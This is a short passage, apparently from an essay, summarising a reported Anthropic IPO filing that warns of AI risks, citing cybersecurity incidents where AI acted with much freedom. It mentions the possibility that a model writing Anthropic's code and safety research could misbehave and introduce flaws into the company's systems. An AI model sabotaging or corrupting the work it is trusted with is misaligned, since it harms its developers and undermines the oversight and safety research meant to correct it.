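Anthropic acknowledged to investors that such events were its problem too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts with a lot of freedom. In a passage that Nolan quotes, the company added that its models were writing more and more of its code and doing more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved while doing this work could introduce flaws into the company's own systems. Customers who read this learn that Claude is good enough for Anthropic to rely on, but that Anthropic sees risks in doing so.
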